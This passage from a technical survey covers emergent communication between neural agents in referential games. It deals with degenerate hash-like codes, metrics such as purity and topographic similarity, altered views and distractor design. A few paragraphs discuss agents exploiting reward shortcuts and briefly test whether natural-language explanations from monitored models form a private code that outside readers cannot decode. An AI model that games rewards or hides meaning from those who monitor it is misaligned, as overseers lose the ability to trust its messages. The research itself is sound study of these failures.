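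They propose measuring the causal influence of communication directly. The experimenter holds everything else the receiver sees fixed, feeds it each possible message m, and records the probability p(a|m) of each choice a. If p(m) is the probability that the sender would send m, and p(a) is the receiver's average probability of choosing a over all messages, then the influence in that round is:

influence = sum over all m and a of p(m) × p(a|m) × log( p(a|m) / p(a) )

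This measure is zero if the message makes no difference. It has to be calculated for each round and then averaged, because in a referential game with shuffled candidates, any symbol will point to the first position about as often as the second. A tally over many rounds would therefore show no connection between symbol and position, even in a perfect pair.

Replacing messages with ones from other rounds is a simpler check. In an ordinary referential game with d candidates, success should fall to 1/d. If it stays higher, the candidates themselves reveal something about the target. The check is especially useful in the same-or-different game, where the early pair that Choi and colleagues observed always answered "different" and would have kept its 75% success rate with any messages.

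Replacing messages with ones from other rounds is better than blanking the channel. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail on an unfamiliar input such as all zeros even if the messages contained nothing useful.

### New categories and new pictures

A pair with a meaningless code can still succeed on kinds of object that it has never seen. Dessì and colleagues tested pairs on 80 categories absent from training, including eucalyptus, yellowtail and drawer. Among the pairs that could communicate about noise, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.8% for the pair with separate vision networks and from 92.8% to 92.7% for the pair with a shared one. Pairs that had trained on differently altered copies of each picture, and were at chance on noise, lost about nine percentage points.

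The test therefore ranks these pairs in the wrong order if we use it to test for concepts. A hash of low-level features works as well on a eucalyptus as on an oak, while a code fitted to the training categories fits new ones less well. Good performance on new categories is useful for someone who wants a flexible protocol, but it is not evidence that the protocol is about objects. If performance does not drop at all, a designer should be slightly suspicious.

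A more revealing test is to show the two agents different pictures of the same kind of thing, so that the sender can no longer rely on details of one photograph. Bouchacourt and Baroni's 72% came from this test. A designer can run it on any trained pair if the pictures are labeled by the kind of thing they show.

### Comparing messages with categories

If the pictures have category labels, the obvious check is whether pictures with the same message belong to the same category. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) measures the share of messages for which one broad category dominates, and treats a relatively high share as a sign that the messages capture concepts.

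This purity measure depends heavily on the number of messages. With four symbols, the brightness pair uses each message for one animal and one vehicle, so purity is 50%, the lowest possible value. With eight symbols, it uses each message for a single picture, so purity is 100%, although the pair still measures only brightness.

As a precaution, a tester can compare the score with that of random groups of the same sizes, or use a measure that corrects for chance, as Mu and Goodman did. A tester can also find the majority category of each message on one set of pictures and use it to predict the categories of another set. The eight-symbol brightness code would fail this second check.

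Measures also differ in how they score synonyms. A pair can have many names for one category and still score high on purity. *Context independence*, another common measure, is based on whether each concept has its own consistent symbol, and *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) points out that synonyms effectively lower the score. A pair that has five names for "dog" and uses them only for dogs has learned about dogs, so a low context independence score would be misleading.

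### The receiver's ranking

In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare look at the receiver's choices instead of the messages. They report how many of the receiver's top five candidates share the target's class, and the average rank of all candidates in that class. On average, the class has 13.7 members among the 128 candidates, including the target.

| Pair | Picked the target | Same class in top five | Average rank of the class |
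|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal hash | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 60 |
| Vision network learned during the game | 94% | 1.50 | 57.1 |
| Vision network with random weights, never trained | 93% | 1.69 | 51.7 |
| Vision network trained beforehand to recognise objects | 90% | 1.86 | 46.3 |
| Ideal class naming that also finds the target | 100% | 5 | 7.35 |

The average rank of the class has two reference values. If the receiver puts the whole class first, its members take ranks 1 to 13.7, which average 7.35. With an ideal hash, the target comes first and the other 12.7 members are scattered over ranks 2 to 128, which average 65, so the class average is (1 + 12.7 × 65) / 13.7, or about 60.

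If we allow for chance hits, as before, the floor for the top five is about 1.4 rather than 1.0, so the pair that learned its own vision network scores barely above a pure hash.

The pair with random weights is an even better baseline. Its vision network never learned any categories, so its scores of 1.69 and 51.7 must come from simple resemblances between pictures of the same class, perhaps the blue around ships and aeroplanes. Only the pair with the pretrained network beat it, and that network had learned its categories from human labels.

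High success also doesn't show what a pair's messages encode. If messages gave only the class, the target would be in the top five 36% of the time, but all three trained pairs placed it there essentially every time, so their messages must contain something besides class. Mihai and Hare acknowledge that this could be meaningful attributes of the object or "some robust hashing scheme", and that they don't have the tools to tell which.

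### RSA against the input and topographic similarity

A low RSA score with the input is a warning sign, but its meaning depends on what the input represents. An agent that kept only whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle would also score low, because the input contains much more information. It therefore helps to compute a second score against the intended concept, with a similarity of 1 for two pictures of the same category and 0 otherwise. Bouchacourt and Baroni's check on photographs of the same kind served roughly this purpose.

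A high similarity score between the agents' representations and the input isn't conclusive either. When Kouwenhoven and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the representations close to the input, the pairs still did better than chance on noise. An agent can represent pictures sensibly but still communicate about their least important features.

Topographic similarity applies the same idea to messages. For many pairs of inputs, the experimenter measures the distance between the two inputs and the distance between their messages. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances. The distance between messages is usually the number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn the first message into the second. The survey *Emergent Language* credits *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) with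 first applying this older measure to neural agents.

Researchers use it mainly to judge whether a code is compositional, meaning that it builds messages from reusable parts, such as one symbol for colour and another for shape. Evidence on its usefulness is mixed:

- *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) prefers it to other measures because of a reported correlation of 0.83 with accuracy on new inputs.
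- *Emergent Communication* found no such relationship in games with images, whether it measured the distance between images with a vision network's features or with labelled attributes.
- Kouwenhoven and colleagues did find one in their image game, with a correlation of 0.856.

Another of their results matters more for detecting degenerate agreement. Topographic similarity correlated at 0.838 with the RSA score between the two agents. Pairs whose representations agreed more had more orderly messages, even though the same pairs were drifting away from the input. A designer who saw topographic similarity rise after a change to the game might conclude that the code had become more meaningful, when the agents had only become better at agreeing with each other.

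We can't tell from the correlation which causes which. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that orderly messages make it easier for the receiver to match the sender's representation. Some runs may also have trained better and scored higher on everything. They recommend reporting agreement between the agents alongside topographic similarity, which seems right either way.

A low topographic similarity score doesn't show that a concept is missing. The English word "cat" is spelled more like "car" than "dog", but it still works as the name for a cat. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) also points out that game accuracy and topographic similarity are both measured within the game, so they don't show whether the messages are useful outside it.

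### An unfamiliar partner

One way to test a protocol outside its original pair is to bring in a new agent. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues did this with a small signalling game in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025). The sender saw one of two states, such as a red or green light, and the receiver chose one of two actions without seeing the state. The sender couldn't see the action. The reward was 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one, and the agents alternated roles.

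After 10,000 rounds, pairs earned the full reward. A further test measured how often the sender, on hearing its own signal, would have done what the receiver did. On average, their actions matched in only 49% of rounds. They matched nearly always in about 40% of the 1,000 runs, and almost never in another 40%.

The second group had settled on two opposite codes. Agent 1 used a certain signal for red, agent 2 used the same signal for green, and each had learned to respond correctly to the other. Communication worked in both directions, so the reward didn't reveal the conflict. But a third agent that heard the signal from both couldn't tell which light it meant. After another 10,000 rounds with a third agent, the average reward was 0.80, equivalent to success in nine rounds out of ten. The runs with shared meanings recovered, while those with opposite codes generally did not.

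An unfamiliar partner is therefore good at exposing co-adaptation, where two agents have adjusted to each other's habits. It is less good at exposing a hash, because a newcomer can also measure brightness and could easily learn the brightness code. Mahaut and colleagues found that a new vision network learned an existing group's protocol faster than the enlarged group could develop one from scratch. This shows that the protocol could be learned, but it doesn't show what the messages referred to.

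Denamganaï used a related test and found that a private code did not explain the weak results of the natural language autoencoders. The test replaced the model that reads the explanations with one that had never trained with the writer. For one of the two autoencoders, the new reader did no worse than the original. For the other, the original reader did better in some of the tests, which suggests a partly private code, but the original reader also did poorly.

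### Reading the messages

The tests so far produce scores, but some recent methods aim to identify what the messages mean. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes an algorithm that needs a list of attributes for each picture. For each value of an attribute, such as "circle", the algorithm collects the messages for all pictures with that value and finds positions where the symbol never changes. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same for every picture in the data set. The result is a list of rules linking patterns of symbols to attributes.

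The algorithm was tested on drawings of two shapes in a given arrangement, such as a filled circle to the right of a cross. For one kind of vision processing, its rules showed that messages indicated some of the shapes and whether both were filled, but not how they were arranged. A success rate can't identify what is missing from a partial protocol like this one.

The algorithm was less informative on photographs of people, animals and round objects. The agents found the target about 95% of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The algorithm extracted between 12 and 25 rules per sender, and for at least one sender each rule tied a whole combination of symbols to a single value, such as "skateboarding". Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may work poorly on codes like this, whose messages have no reusable parts. It also can't find rules about attributes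 that aren't on the list. Running it again with the attributes shuffled among the pictures would show how many rules arise by chance.

Mahaut and colleagues studied messages made of continuous numbers instead of symbols, so they used sparse autoencoders to analyze them. These networks learn to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, and the hope is that a person can interpret each feature. The team reports some evidence of high-level concepts in the messages as well as low-level image features.

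A third approach is to give the messages to an outside reader and test whether it can use them to pick the right answer from a set of alternatives. The result depends on the alternatives. In Denamganaï's tests on one of the monitored models, readers scored 58% to 74% when they only had to identify which conversation an explanation came from, where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence. When the alternatives were similar but false accounts, the readers based on the autoencoder's own second model scored about 18%. They had no significant advantage left once Denamganaï paraphrased the true account. The easier test alone would have made the explanations seem much more useful than they were.

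### Editing the picture

A message can be related to a concept because the pair uses the concept or because it uses something that usually occurs with it, and none of the comparisons with categories can distinguish these cases. Lowe and colleagues recommend testing the relationship with an intervention, in which the experimenter changes one property of the input, keeps the rest as constant as possible, and sees whether the message changes.

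With the brightness pair, for example, an experimenter could lighten the photograph of the crow until it was as bright as the one of the swan. The message would change from A to D, although the picture would still show a crow. Replacing the fox with the red bus would leave the message at C, although the picture would now show a vehicle instead of an animal. A pair that used the intended concept would keep the same message for the lightened crow and change it for the bus.

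Editing a picture and checking whether the message changes is the most direct of the tests. It is easy with computer-generated pictures but harder with photographs, because turning a fox into a bus changes thousands of pixels as well as the category. The experimenter also has to guess which properties to edit. If lightening a crow doesn't change the message, the pair isn't using brightness, but it may still be using the texture of the background.

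## Showing the two agents different views of the same thing

Editing a picture shows which properties a trained pair depends on, and a designer can use the same idea during training. If the two agents never see the same brightness, crop or photograph, a pair that relies on those details loses rounds, so training pushes it to rely on something else. Researchers have tried many versions, from adding a little noise to one agent's picture to giving one agent a sound and the other a picture. The effects ranged from almost none to a complete change in what the pair communicated.

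### What two views have in common

Lazaridou and colleagues explain the idea using common knowledge, a concept from game theory. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They argue that players can coordinate only on common knowledge. When both agents see the same photograph of a dog, they can coordinate on any pixel in it. When they see photographs of two different dogs, they have to coordinate on something the photographs share.

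Taken literally, this is a bit too strict. Two agents can coordinate fairly well on a property that each measures with small errors, even though neither can be sure what the other measured. Information theory gives a version that allows for degrees. Let X be the sender's view of the target, Y the receiver's view of it, and M the message. The sender computes M from X alone, perhaps with some randomness of its own, so M can be related to Y only through X. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, then gives:

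I(M; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits one variable provides about another. The message can't provide more information about the receiver's view than the two views share.

This also limits how often a pair can win. If the distractors are independent of the target, the message can provide at most I(M; Y) bits about which candidate is the target. Picking one candidate out of 128 takes 7 bits, so a pair can win nearly every round only if its two views share about 7 bits of information. Ten equally common classes provide only 3.3 bits, so a pair that communicates only the class wins about 8% of such rounds.

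The bound limits how much information is shared, but not what it is about. Seven shared bits about average colour are as useful to the agents as seven shared bits about objects.

### A hash that survives small differences

Suppose the sender's message is an 11-bit hash of its view. The receiver applies the same hash function to its own view of the target, but the difference between the views flips each bit independently with probability 0.05. All 11 bits match with probability 0.95^11, or 57%. If the probability of a flip is 0.01, they match 90% of the time. With identical views they would always match, so even a small chance of flipping each bit makes an exact hash noticeably less reliable.

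But the receiver can still choose the candidate whose hash differs from the message in the fewest bits. This strategy wins about 79% of rounds against 127 random distractors when bits flip with probability 0.05, and about 94% when they flip with probability 0.01.

A longer hash helps even more. Mihai and Hare's channel, with five symbols from a vocabulary of 100, can carry 33 bits. If the agents can find 33 independent bits that each flip with probability 0.05, the candidate whose hash is closest to the message is the target more than 99% of the time, because the extra bits work like an error-correcting code. The views would have to differ much more to defeat this hash. If each bit flipped with probability 0.3, the two views would share only about 0.12 bits per bit of hash, or 3.9 bits in total, short of the 7 needed.

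Small differences between views may therefore just teach the pair a more robust hash.

### Different photographs of the same kind of thing

Lazaridou and colleagues tested their argument by showing the two agents different photographs of the same kind of thing. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The distractor photographs differed in the same way. The table compares this game with the original for the four settings the researchers tried in both. Purity is again the share of objects that match the majority category of their group.

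| Sender | Vocabulary | Success, same → different photographs | Purity | Purity above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 | 100% → 100% | 41% → 45% | 18 → 21 points |
| Informed | 10 | 100% → 100% | 32% → 37% | 15 → 19 points |
| Agnostic | 100 | 99% → 92% | 19% → 23% | 4 → 7 points |
| Agnostic | 10 | 99% → 98% | 21% → 28% | 6 → 12 points |

The last column is a reconstruction, because the figures that Lazaridou and colleagues give as the excess over chance in the original game are probably chance levels, as we saw earlier. Those for the new game can't be chance levels, because one of them is 7%, which is too low for a sender with two symbols. On this reading, chance is almost the same in both games (15% to 23% in one and 16% to 24% in the other), as expected when the objects and categories didn't change. Purity above chance then rose in all four settings, but only by 3 to 6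 points. Taken at face value, the published figures would instead mean that it fell in three of the four.

The effect was probably this small for several reasons. The agents received their photographs as features from a network trained to recognise objects, which had already discarded much of what distinguishes one dog from another. The game also still had only one distractor, and the sender still saw both pictures, so it could keep sending "higher" or "lower" on some feature, as long as that feature was fairly stable across photographs of the same kind. The agnostic sender won 92% of its rounds with only two symbols.

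The choice of categories probably mattered too. The researchers measured purity against 20 broad categories, such as mammal and weapon, but the two views shared a specific kind of object, one of 463. A pair can succeed by using arbitrary labels for beavers, bears and bayonets, without grouping the two mammals together. In Mu and Goodman's game, by contrast, the views shared exactly the concept that the researchers measured, such as "red triangle", and the match between messages and concepts improved much more.

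This method also requires someone to sort the photographs into categories by hand, as Dessì and colleagues point out. A designer who already has those category labels could often train an ordinary classifier instead.

### Altered copies of one picture

The alternative is data augmentation, which makes two views from a single picture by altering it at random and needs no labels. In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare compared several alterations in their game with 128 candidates. The table shows results for pairs that learned their vision networks during the game. As before, the average class rank runs from about 60 for an ideal hash to 7.35 for perfect class naming.

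| Difference between the views | Picked the target | Same class in top five | Average rank of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 1.50 | 57.1 |
| Noise added to the sender's picture | 94% | 1.51 | 57.3 |
| Sender's picture rotated by a random number of quarter turns | 92% | 1.59 | 55.8 |
| Noise and rotation | 90% | 1.58 | 55.8 |
| Independent crops, flips and colour changes for both agents | 72% | 2.00 | 42.4 |

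The training pictures in the first row also had random colour changes and flips, but both agents received the same altered copy, so the variation did not prevent hashing. To prevent it, the alterations have to differ between the agents.

It isn't surprising that noise had no effect. Averaging over all 1,024 pixels of these 32 by 32 pictures shrinks independent noise to a thirty-second of its size, so a hash built from averages would hardly change. Rotation moves the pixels but leaves every colour in the picture. Mihai and Hare also suggest that the sender may learn to undo a change made only to its own picture, which is harder when both agents' pictures change.

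Cropping and recolouring each agent's picture independently had a much larger effect. It moved the average class rank about a third of the way from an ideal hash to perfect class naming, compared with about a twentieth for identical pictures. The agents also did slightly better on both class measures than a pair that saw identical pictures through a vision network pretrained on human labels. That pair scored 1.86 and 46.3.

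Some of this gain may not reflect better vision. When the vision network had fixed random weights, the average class rank still improved from 51.7 to 47.9, although the number in the top five stayed at 1.7. The networks that could learn improved by about 15 ranks.

The messages still contained a lot of information besides class, since this pair ranked the target in the top five 98% of the time. As with the pairs that saw identical pictures, the extra information could be meaningful, or it could come from what Mihai and Hare call "highly-robust hash codes", like the 33-bit one above.

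### A larger experiment

Dessì and colleagues used the same kinds of alteration, plus blurring, on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested their pairs in more ways. The table shows how often each pair picked the target from 128 candidates, where chance is 0.8%.

| Views in training | Vision networks | Identical pictures | Identical pictures, new categories | Altered copies | Noise |
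|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 1.9% | 43.4% |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 0.9% | 84.7% |
| Altered independently | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 65.6% | 0.8% |
| Altered independently | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 0.8% |
| SimCLR, converted to symbols | Shared | 56.9% | 47.4% | 42.9% | 0.8% |

On altered copies, the success rate of pairs trained on identical pictures fell from over 90% to chance or just above it, so their codes must have relied almost entirely on details that the alterations destroyed. Pairs trained on altered copies still won about 65% of the time.

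The noise results support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence, because a pair can fail on noise for other reasons. For example, Dessì and colleagues also trained the older "informed" sender in this game. It performed at chance on noise without alterations and rose to 3.6% with them.

Training on altered copies with separate vision networks modestly improved how well the sender's symbols matched object categories. Their normalised mutual information with the categories was 0.58, compared with 0.50 after training on identical pictures. Symbols assigned at random would score about 0.5, because the 50,000 test pictures are spread over 1,000 categories and 2,048 symbols. Very few pictures share both a category and a symbol, which inflates the score.

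Another measure avoids most of this problem. It compares pictures given the same symbol by how close their categories are in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The average closeness rose from 0.08 to 0.18. Some symbols had recognisable themes that cut across the official categories, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark.

The strongest evidence comes from the vision networks. Dessì and colleagues froze the sender's network after the game and trained a simple classifier on its output. The classifier's accuracy over 1,000 categories was about 60% for pairs trained on altered copies, but below 5% for those trained on identical pictures. A network trained directly on the category labels reached 76.5%.

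### The link with contrastive learning

The last row of the table is for SimCLR, a well-known contrastive learning method for training vision networks without labels. Two copies of one network receive differently altered versions of the same picture, and each turns its version into a vector. Training makes vectors for the same picture more similar and vectors for different pictures less similar. The other pictures act as distractors, so the networks can't succeed by giving every picture the same vector.

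Dessì and colleagues point out that this closely resembles a referential game. The main differences are that SimCLR's "messages" are vectors instead of symbols, both sides use the same weights, and neither side has a special role as sender or receiver. SimCLR plays the game worse than the trained pairs when its vectors are converted to symbols, but it wasn't designed for that. A classifier using SimCLR's visual features reaches 60.6% accuracy, about the same as one using features from the pairs that trained on altered copies.

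Comparing the game to SimCLR helps explain why the agents' views have to differ. In SimCLR, two copies of the same network would produce the same vector from identical pictures even before training, so the task would be trivial. Agents in a referential game start with different weights and have to learn to agree on symbols. But once they agree, training on identical pictures does no more to make them learn about objects than it does in SimCLR.

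Mihai and Hare got their improvement using SimCLR's alterations with a different vision network and loss. They concluded that SimCLR's value lies more in what it encourages the network to learn than in its particular loss. Game designers can therefore borrow alterations that already work well in contrastive learning.

### Choosing the views

Agents that see different views of the same thing can still agree on any property the views share, but they can't learn properties that the views don't share. The clearest demonstration is in *Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020). Each picture showed one coloured shape on a three-by-three grid, and the receiver had four candidates to choose from. In one version of the game, the target object was in a different position in each agent's picture. In another, only the overall brightness differed.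 After training the agents, the researchers trained a separate network to predict each property of the target from the messages alone.

| Difference between the views | Game success | Shape | Colour | Size | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 56% | 84% | 86% | 98% | 98% |
| Position | 91% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Brightness | 99% | 54% | 82% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
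| Guessing | 25% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 33% | 33% |

When both agents saw the same picture, their messages mostly gave the object's position. Moving the object between views removed position from the messages entirely, and they described colour, size and shape instead. Changing the brightness had almost no effect on the messages, because the agents could still use position.

There are only 18 different objects if position is ignored, so a distractor sometimes shows the same object as the target. If the distractors are independent, even a perfect pair would win only about 92% of rounds. The drop in success to 91% is therefore not a sign of poor learning.

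However, the pairs that ignored position did worse on new objects. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues retrained the pairs without red triangles, blue squares or green circles, then tested them with these objects as targets. Pairs trained with moved objects succeeded 33% of the time, and pairs trained on identical pictures 60%. A pair that communicates position can succeed with a red triangle without having seen one. As with the hashes in Dessì and colleagues' experiment, the pairs that had learned less about objects did better on new categories.

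A designer can use the table below to think through a choice of views before training.

| How the views differ | What the agents may still agree on | What they can no longer learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Average brightness, colours, large shapes | Very fine texture |
| Crops | Colour statistics, lighting, texture | Position in the frame |
| Crops and strong colour changes | Outlines, texture, scenery | Colour, such as whether a tomato is ripe |
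| Rotations | Colours, texture | Which way up something is, such as a 6 or a 9 |
| Different photographs of one kind | The kind, but also its typical colours and background | Which individual it is |

Relying on cropping alone to make the views differ is a common mistake. Two crops of a snowy field are both mostly white, so the agents can match them by colour without recognising anything in them. As a simple check, the designer can compute the average colour of each view and measure how often the closest match among the candidates is the target. If it often is, the agents will probably learn to match by colour too. The designer can then change the colours independently in each view, unless colour is part of the intended concept.

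Generated images give much more control. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, defined an object by its colour, size and shape, which gave 64 objects with 1,500 images each. Sender and receiver could see the same object with a different floor colour, wall colour and orientation. The distractors always showed other objects, so the properties that defined an object were also the ones that the agents needed to win. (The vision networks had already learned to classify the 64 objects, so this is not a test of whether the game alone would teach them.)

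*Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations* (2023) describes a narrower design, in which the two views differ in one chosen factor and match in all others. This makes it clear which factor the agents have to ignore, but they can still use any of the others for a hash.

Denamganaï and Walker call these games object-focused, because the agents have to recognise an object from any viewpoint, while in a stimulus-focused game they only have to recognise the exact picture. Denamganaï also treats different wordings of one meaning as different views of it, so paraphrasing a text is like photographing an object from another side.

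### Different networks, viewpoints and senses

Giving the agents different vision networks does not replace giving them different pictures. Mahaut and colleagues paired seven frozen vision networks in all 42 mixed combinations. With 64-number messages, mixed pairs won 99.2% of rounds on average, compared with 98.6% for pairs with the same network. Both agents still saw the same picture, and their networks evidently kept enough of the same information about it for them to succeed.

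The networks matter more if they represent pictures very differently. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) gave their two agents different networks and different crops of the same photograph. The agents received no reward for communicating successfully. One agent proposed a caption of up to five symbols, and the other tended to adopt it if it fitted its own view better than the caption it would have used.

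The researchers then used one agent's caption to pick the right picture out of ten, as represented by the other agent. This worked 76% of the time when the two vision networks were the same, 62% when they were moderately different and 36% when they were very different. The moderately different pair shared 39% fewer captions than the matched pair, but each caption covered a similarly narrow range of pictures. The very different pair had even fewer captions, and these covered much more varied pictures. These results fit the information bound and show that a larger difference between agents can make messages vaguer without making them more meaningful.

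The crops themselves were mild, since each kept at least 80% of the photograph. Two such crops overlap in at least 60% of it.

Ochiai and colleagues also found a failure that giving the agents different views can't prevent. When the agents accepted every proposal, they ended up with only three or four captions on average, compared with about 91 under the normal rule. They agreed strongly but communicated very little. Agents can agree on a constant message however much their views differ, so something else has to discourage it, as the distractors do in a referential game.

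Changing an agent's viewpoint can make information harder to use without removing it. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, placed a speaker and a listener at different points in a simulated room with three identical balls and had the speaker describe one ball in English. "The ball on the left" may be wrong for a listener facing the other way, so the speaker has to work out what the listener sees. Pairs of people succeeded 88% of the time. With human listeners, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time, and 69% after training on whether listeners had understood it. Different viewpoints alone would not stop two agents from using a private code, but a human listener would not understand one.

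The agents can also receive different types of input. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (Pitzer and Mihai, 2026), the sender received a sound, such as a dog barking, and the receiver had to pick the matching picture. In one version of the game, the sounds and pictures came from separate collections, so a bark and a photograph of a dog had little in common except their class. Pairing them requires class labels, as does pairing different photographs of one kind of thing.

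With 5-bit messages, the best accuracy was 70% for these pairs and 87% for pairs in which both agents heard sounds. With 10-bit messages, the two were almost equal, at 81% and 82%.

The sender's messages still carried information about pitch, which was of little use to a receiver looking at pictures. Even among sounds of one class, messages for low-pitched sounds tended to resemble each other. Pitzer and Mihai found this pattern in both types of pair, though it was weaker when the receiver saw pictures. The reward did not penalise the sender for including pitch.

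## Choosing the candidates and the task so that the shortcut fails

Giving the agents different views removes details that a hash relies on. A designer can also change what earns the reward by choosing which candidates the receiver sees or giving the receiver a different task. Choi and colleagues had to do this in an early version of their same-or-different game because their agents communicated colour and ignored shape.

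### What a colour-only pair earns

The game had eight colours and five shapes, which makes 40 kinds of object, and the researchers at first paired objects at random. If the sender names only the colour, and the receiver answers "same" whenever its own object has that colour, the receiver is wrong only when its object is one of the four kinds that share the colour but not the shape. It is right for the other 36 kinds, or 90% of the time, and accuracy in training did level off between 90% and 92%.

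Choi and colleagues then fixed the mix of pairs. In 25% of pairs both agents saw the same kind of object, in 30% the objects shared only their shape, and in 20% they shared only their colour. The remaining 25% were random. A colour-only pair is now right in all of the same-object and same-shape rounds, in none of the same-colour rounds, and in 90% of the random ones:

0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 77.5%

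The same arithmetic works for other simple strategies.

| Strategy | Random pairs | Fixed mix |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "different" | 97.5% | 74.4% |
| Communicate colour only | 90% | 77.5% |
| Communicate shape only | 82.5% | 65.6% |
| Communicate both | 100% | 100% |

The top row shows that if the pairs had been completely random, only one in 40 would have matched, and a receiver that ignored the messages would have beaten one that used colour. The early batches therefore probably contained some extra matching pairs. A matching share of about 7% to 20% would fit, because using colour then beats the constant answer and scores 91% to 92%.

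Under the fixed mix, a pair that already communicates colour can gain 22.5 points by adding shape, instead of 10 at most. The mix was still kinder to colour than it had to be. If the researchers had swapped the 30% and the 20%, a colour-only pair would have earned 67.5%, less than a pair that always answered "different". (They say that other ratios could work equally well.)

A designer can do this calculation for any game before training. It should cover strategies that use a constant answer, each property on its own, and a hash with as many values as the channel allows. If one of these scores nearly as high as the intended concept, the trained pair may well learn it instead of the concept.

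### More distractors

Adding distractors is an obvious way to make a referential game harder. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* shows how this can affect the messages. The agents saw pictures of single objects, again in eight colours and five shapes, and learned to process the pixels from the reward alone.

| Distractors | Object's position in the two views | Colours and shapes | Messages used | Success | Main content of the messages |
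|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Same | 8 and 5 | 1,068 | 94% | Position |
| 1 | Same | 8 and 5 | 13 | 93% | Unclear |
| 1 | Different | 8 and 5 | 8 | 86% | Mostly colour |
| 1 | Different | 5 and 5 | 5 | 90% | Colour |

With one distractor, 13 messages were plenty. With 19 distractors, 13 messages would succeed at most 52% of the time by the formula for a hash, so the pair needed a much larger code. But the larger code described the object's location. The beginning of the message gave the horizontal position and the end gave the vertical one.

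The reward favoured this because, by the same formula, a pair that named colour and shape perfectly would have won only about 79% of rounds against 19 distractors. Other candidates would often have been the same kind of object. To reach 94%, the agents had to communicate something else, and they could use position. Too many random distractors can therefore make communicating the intended concept less rewarding than using a shortcut.

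The last row of the table shows that balancing a data set can leave a shortcut in place. With five colours and five shapes, a colour-only pair has to guess in one round out of five and wins 90% of rounds. A shape-only pair would also win 90%. The equal numbers removed colour's advantage, but the agents still chose colour. If half of the distractors had shared the target's colour, a colour-only pair would have won only 75%.

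### More similar distractors

Distractors can also be harder because they resemble the target. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* grades games this way, from those with unrelated distractors to those with semantically related ones. Agents would presumably learn more about goats by distinguishing them from sheep than from aubergines.

The paper with the coloured shapes also tested this, using 463 concepts described by lists of attributes, with four distractors per round. In one version the distractors were random. In the other, they were things that often appear in the same photograph captions as the target, so a goat was more likely to come with a sheep and a cow.

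Early in training, pairs in the second version reached up to 40% success, compared with 20% by chance, through a degenerate strategy of picking at random among the candidates that fitted the topic. After that, they learned more slowly than pairs with random distractors. When a designer chooses distractors to match the target, the candidates alone may reveal the target, because it is the one that all the others match. Replacing the messages with ones from other rounds would detect such a leak.

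The similar distractors also changed which concepts shared a message. When messages could have up to five symbols, concepts that shared a message had a median similarity of 0.43 with random distractors and 0.17 with caption-based ones. The pair had to tell apart similar concepts, such as a sheep and a goat, so it gave them different messages.

Ben Zion and colleagues explain this effect. They analyse a game in which the distractor never has the same label as the target. With two candidates, equally common labels and the best possible receiver, an optimal sender minimises

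sum over m of P(m)² − sum over m and y of P(m, y)²

where m is a message and y a label. This is the probability that two random inputs share a message but not a label. The sender loses nothing by giving a single message to everything with the same label. If all distractors have the *same* label as the target, the incentive is reversed. The sender then has to give inputs with the same label different messages, and Ben Zion and colleagues expect the messages to carry little information about the label.

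This choice matters a lot for the eight pictures from the first section, where one agent pair communicates four bands of brightness and the other communicates only "animal" or "vehicle".

| Distractor | Brightness pair | Animal-or-vehicle pair |
|---|---|---|
| Any other picture | 93% | 79% |
| Always the other kind | 87.5% | 100% |
| Always the same kind | 100% | 50% |

The brightness pair most easily rules out the distractors that someone who thinks in categories would find hardest. These distractors are useful only if the intended concept is finer than the category, such as the species of animal, and even then a pair could succeed just as well with a finer hash.

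When every distractor comes from a different category than the target, the category is enough to identify the target, but a random hash with many messages does almost as well. With one distractor and 100 equally common messages, the hash wins about 99.5% of rounds, so learning the categories could add only half a percentage point. Learning them helps more when there are more distractors or fewer messages.

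In games played in English, harder distractors have had clearer benefits. *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind* (2023) trained speakers to describe images to a listener. Speakers trained on harder distractors wrote more fluent and precise descriptions, in one case correctly calling something a baseball bat rather than an umbrella. Choosing distractors with similar captions raised the F1 score for nouns from 0.41 to 0.49, while choosing visually similar ones produced the most fluent sentences. Training on harder distractors did not consistently improve performance against easier ones. A speaker of English has less freedom to invent a hash, so the benefit may not carry over to agents that start without a language.

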